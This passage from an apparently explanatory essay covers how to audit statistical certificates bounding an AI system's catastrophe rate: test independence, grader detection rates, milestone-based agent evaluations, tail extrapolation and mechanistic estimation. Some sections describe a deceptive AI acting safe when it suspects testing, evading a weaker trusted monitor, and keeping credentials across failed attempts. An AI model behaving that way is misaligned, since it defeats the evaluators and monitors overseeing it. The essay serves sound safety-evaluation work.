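The first thing to check is M, which must be the largest loss that any case can cause. The tester should have written it down before the test. The certificate fails this check if M is only the largest loss in the sample, or if someone can describe a plausible case with a higher loss. If the worst catastrophe causes a loss of 50,000 instead of 10,000, the limit on the expected loss from catastrophes is 1.5, not 0.30. This is easy to repair with the two-part method. A change to the definition of a catastrophe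 after the test is a worse sign, especially if it turned a recorded catastrophe into an ordinary loss.

### How the tester drew the cases

The next check is whether the cases were independent. They may not be if the same user, document or template appears in many of them. Suppose the 100,000 cases are really 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each. If each prompt either always leads to a catastrophe or never does, the test contains only 1,000 independent cases, and the limit rises from 3 to 300 in 100,000. More answers to the same prompt are a poor substitute for new prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

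The test cases must also come from the deployment distribution. This condition fails if a kind of case appears in deployment logs but not in the test, or if its share of cases differs greatly between the two. Importance weights can correct only for differences that the tester can measure. A harder problem is a system that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, considers systems that pretend to be harmless during training so that they can cause harm later. If such a system can reliably tell test cases from real ones, a clean test record puts no limit on its catastrophe rate in deployment.

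Reuse of the test cases is easier to detect, because a reader can compare the test dates with the dates of any changes. If anyone changed the model, its instructions or its safeguards after seeing results on these cases, the certificate applies at most to the old version. A test that ended early because the results looked good is also suspect, unless the tester used a bound that holds whenever testing stops.

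### How many claims δ covers

A company that certifies 20 systems at δ = 0.05 each may issue one wrong certificate on average. For 95% confidence in all 20 at once, each certificate needs δ = 0.0025, which doubles the limit after a clean test from 3.0 to 6.0 in 100,000. The sign of failure is a report that leaves out some of the results the tester computed, for example by giving only the best of several models or only one of several kinds of harm.

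Claims calculated from a single limit on p, such as the risk for different values of M, use no additional δ. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* applies the same principle to tests of AI agents, where one failure probability covers a table of claims. According to the paper, the simple calculation no longer applies if evaluators choose the acceptance rule, or which parts of the test to count, after seeing the results.

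### Whether the grader detects catastrophes

If a grader detects only a share s of catastrophes, the test bounds the rate of detected catastrophes, sp, instead of the true rate, p. A grader that misses half of them doubles the bounds on the true rate, to 6 in 100,000, and on the expected loss from catastrophes, to 0.60.

The tester can measure s by mixing known catastrophes into the cases. If the grader catches all 50 of them, and δ is split equally between the two limits, then s is at least 93% and p is at most 4.0 in 100,000. If the grader misses several, the tester has to divide by a lower s, which raises the limit on p. If nobody has measured s, the certificate limits only how often the grader flags a case, not how often catastrophes happen.

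The known catastrophes must resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure when the system is more capable than its grader. The Alignment Research Center considers a weaker, trusted AI system that checks the actions of a stronger one. A small chance of detecting each kind of catastrophe would still be useful, because a deceptive system would trigger the detector more often than a harmless one. But if the stronger system can identify catastrophic actions that the weaker one can never recognize, it can take them without triggering the detector.

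### From a rate per case to a number of catastrophes

If a bound limits the chance of catastrophe to 3 in 100,000 per use, the expected number of catastrophes over a million uses is at most 30. This holds even if the uses are not independent, because expected values always add. The true expected number may be lower than 30.

If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At the highest rate that n clean cases allow, this equals

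1 − δ^(N/n).

When the deployment is as long as the test, the formula gives 95%, so a clean test of a million cases cannot rule out a 95% chance of a catastrophe in the next million uses. Lowering that figure to 5% requires a test about 58 times as long as the deployment. The operator's 100,000 clean cases are enough for only about 1,700 uses.

Popular AI systems handle far more. Angell and colleagues calculate that at a million queries a day, a harmful output with a one-in-a-million probability occurs about once a day on average (although 37% of days would have none). *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that such an output would occur thousands of times a day in the most heavily used systems.

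Safety requirements often refer to hours of operation, so they also need converting to a failure probability per input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. For software that processes ten inputs a second, this allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

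### Forty failed attempts

When a catastrophe takes several steps, the conversion also depends on what happens between attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared state just before each one. In a published evaluation with four milestones, two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every milestone, a total of forty failures each.

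The paper asks how many attempts such an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. An attempt here is one try at one milestone. If the agent passes each milestone with probability s, it fails all forty runs with probability (1 − s)⁴⁰. At 97.5% confidence, s can therefore be as high as

1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%.

Suppose any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, a run of four can end at B − 3 different points, so by the union bound the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)s⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, any four successes are enough, and the bound from the same record stays below 1% for only up to 10 attempts. Unequal success rates do not change either figure.

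An operator who wrongly assumes that failures erase all progress can greatly underestimate the risk. An agent that keeps its progress and passes each milestone 8.8% of the time would have a more than 99.9% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. Before using the larger budget, an operator should check whether the agent can save files, notes or access credentials that survive a failure. The difference between the two assumptions grows with the budget. To certify that the chance of completion over a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed runs if failures erase everything, and 16 million if they erase nothing.

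Both budgets assume that, whatever has happened so far in deployment, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared state. The test does not check this assumption, which could fail if the agent learns from its mistakes or reaches a milestone in a better position than the one the evaluators prepared.

Multiplying the milestones' success rates can also fail if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 1% of deployments some weakness in the environment makes every attempt succeed, and that in the rest every attempt fails. Evaluators who test two milestones in separate environments would measure a success rate of 1% for each. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

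Running the task from start to finish can expose the problem. If the agent passes a milestone more often in these runs than from the prepared state, the certificate does not apply. The paper cites Højmark and colleagues, who reported that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

### When the test would take too long

Suppose a service is used a million times a day, and one catastrophe a year on average is acceptable. Certifying that rate takes 1.1 billion test cases without a catastrophe, or 30 years of testing at 100,000 cases a day. Simulating deployment does not avoid the problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation, which estimates how common various behaviours are, loses resolution when events become rare enough.

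Engineers who build aircraft software have faced this problem for decades. For the ten-hour mission above, Butler and Finelli calculate that a tester with one copy of the system would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. Testing faster than real time could shorten the wait to about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, but flight-control software receives at least ten a second. Testers also have to judge whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

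Butler and Finelli also reject finding and fixing bugs until the failure rate is low enough, then extrapolating the trend. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. A line through the logarithms of these figures suggests that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs were removed. Even if the trend held, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

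An operator who needs such a low rate therefore has to replace most of the testing with an assumption.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A count of catastrophes treats a near miss and a perfectly safe case alike. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) distinguishes them by measuring, for each query, the probability q that it leads to the unwanted behaviour. The paper turns q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and plots the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. For the highest scores, the points usually lie close to a straight line, as extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. The paper fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the score that only one query in n should exceed.

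In tests on requests for dangerous information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest q among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, that figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but a certificate at δ = 0.05 can be too low at most 5% of the time. The forecasts also have no error bars, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when deployment queries differ from test queries.

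*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the method. The line must stay straight up to the deployment scale, and the test must contain the kinds of query that produce the highest scores in deployment. The paper illustrates the second with a type of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million queries and usually makes the model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million queries would probably contain no such prompts, but ten billion deployment queries would contain about a hundred, and a line fitted to the other queries' scores can't account for them.

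They also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted behaviour was starting a response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. To fix this, they trained the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments.

An operator with 100,000 scored cases can check the method by fitting the line to a random 1,000 of them and comparing its forecast with the highest scores among the rest. If the forecast is much too low, the operator should not use the method. A good forecast supports the line only down to rates of about 1 in 100,000, and the operator must still assume that the line stays straight at lower rates.

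### Estimating from the model's internals

Another approach is to calculate the catastrophe rate from the model's weights, without finding a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active in 1% of cases. If the features are independent, the catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for any test to measure. The Alignment Research Center uses this example to explain how knowledge of a network's structure could replace sampling.

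The result depends on modelling the relationships between features correctly. The same post describes a network that computes a complicated yes/no function of the input twice and checks whether the answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that models one layer at a time may treat them as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of agreement. If agreement triggered a catastrophe, the estimate would be half the true rate. At the time of the post, the centre's methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

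Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for this problem from small language models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for inputs that produce the rare output often found none and returned an estimate of zero. An existing method that uses the model's internal activations avoids this, but it treats parts of the activations as independent and tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events. Parulekar and Liu's method replaces the independence assumption with a fitted distribution of activations, so a poor fit biases the estimate. They suggest that the method that overestimates may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risk.

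The centre has since beaten sampling on a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic neural networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method tracks the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. At such low probabilities, sampling was less accurate than always guessing zero.

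These networks were untrained. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make complicated relationships between activations important, and the method would then need extra information about which relationships to track. The error guarantee is also an average over random networks, so it does not bound the error for any particular one. An operator therefore cannot yet use this approach to certify a trained model.

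### Relying on prior evidence

The remaining option is to combine the test with other evidence about the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the classic argument that testing alone cannot establish ultra-high reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

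A Bayesian calculation shows how much the other evidence has to contribute. Suppose it is worth m clean cases, in the sense that the operator's beliefs about p before the test have a density proportional to exp(−mp). After n clean test cases, the 95% upper limit on p is about

ln(20)/(m + n).

With no prior evidence, this limit is the rule of three. To reach a limit of one in a billion with n = 100,000, the prior evidence m has to be about 3 billion, which is 30,000 times what the test contributes. Someone who doubts the prior evidence therefore has no reason to be reassured by the clean record.

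Such strong evidence is hard to find. A proof that covers nearly all inputs can provide it if the operator knows how often the remaining inputs occur. A long record of safe operation can also help, but only if the system and its uses have stayed much the same.

Engineers have also tried to build a reliable system from several separately written versions of a program, which vote on each output. As with the two safeguards earlier, the gain depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. To show directly that the versions fail together less than once in a billion cases, a tester would need about 3 billion cases without a joint failure, as many as it would take to test a single program against the same target.
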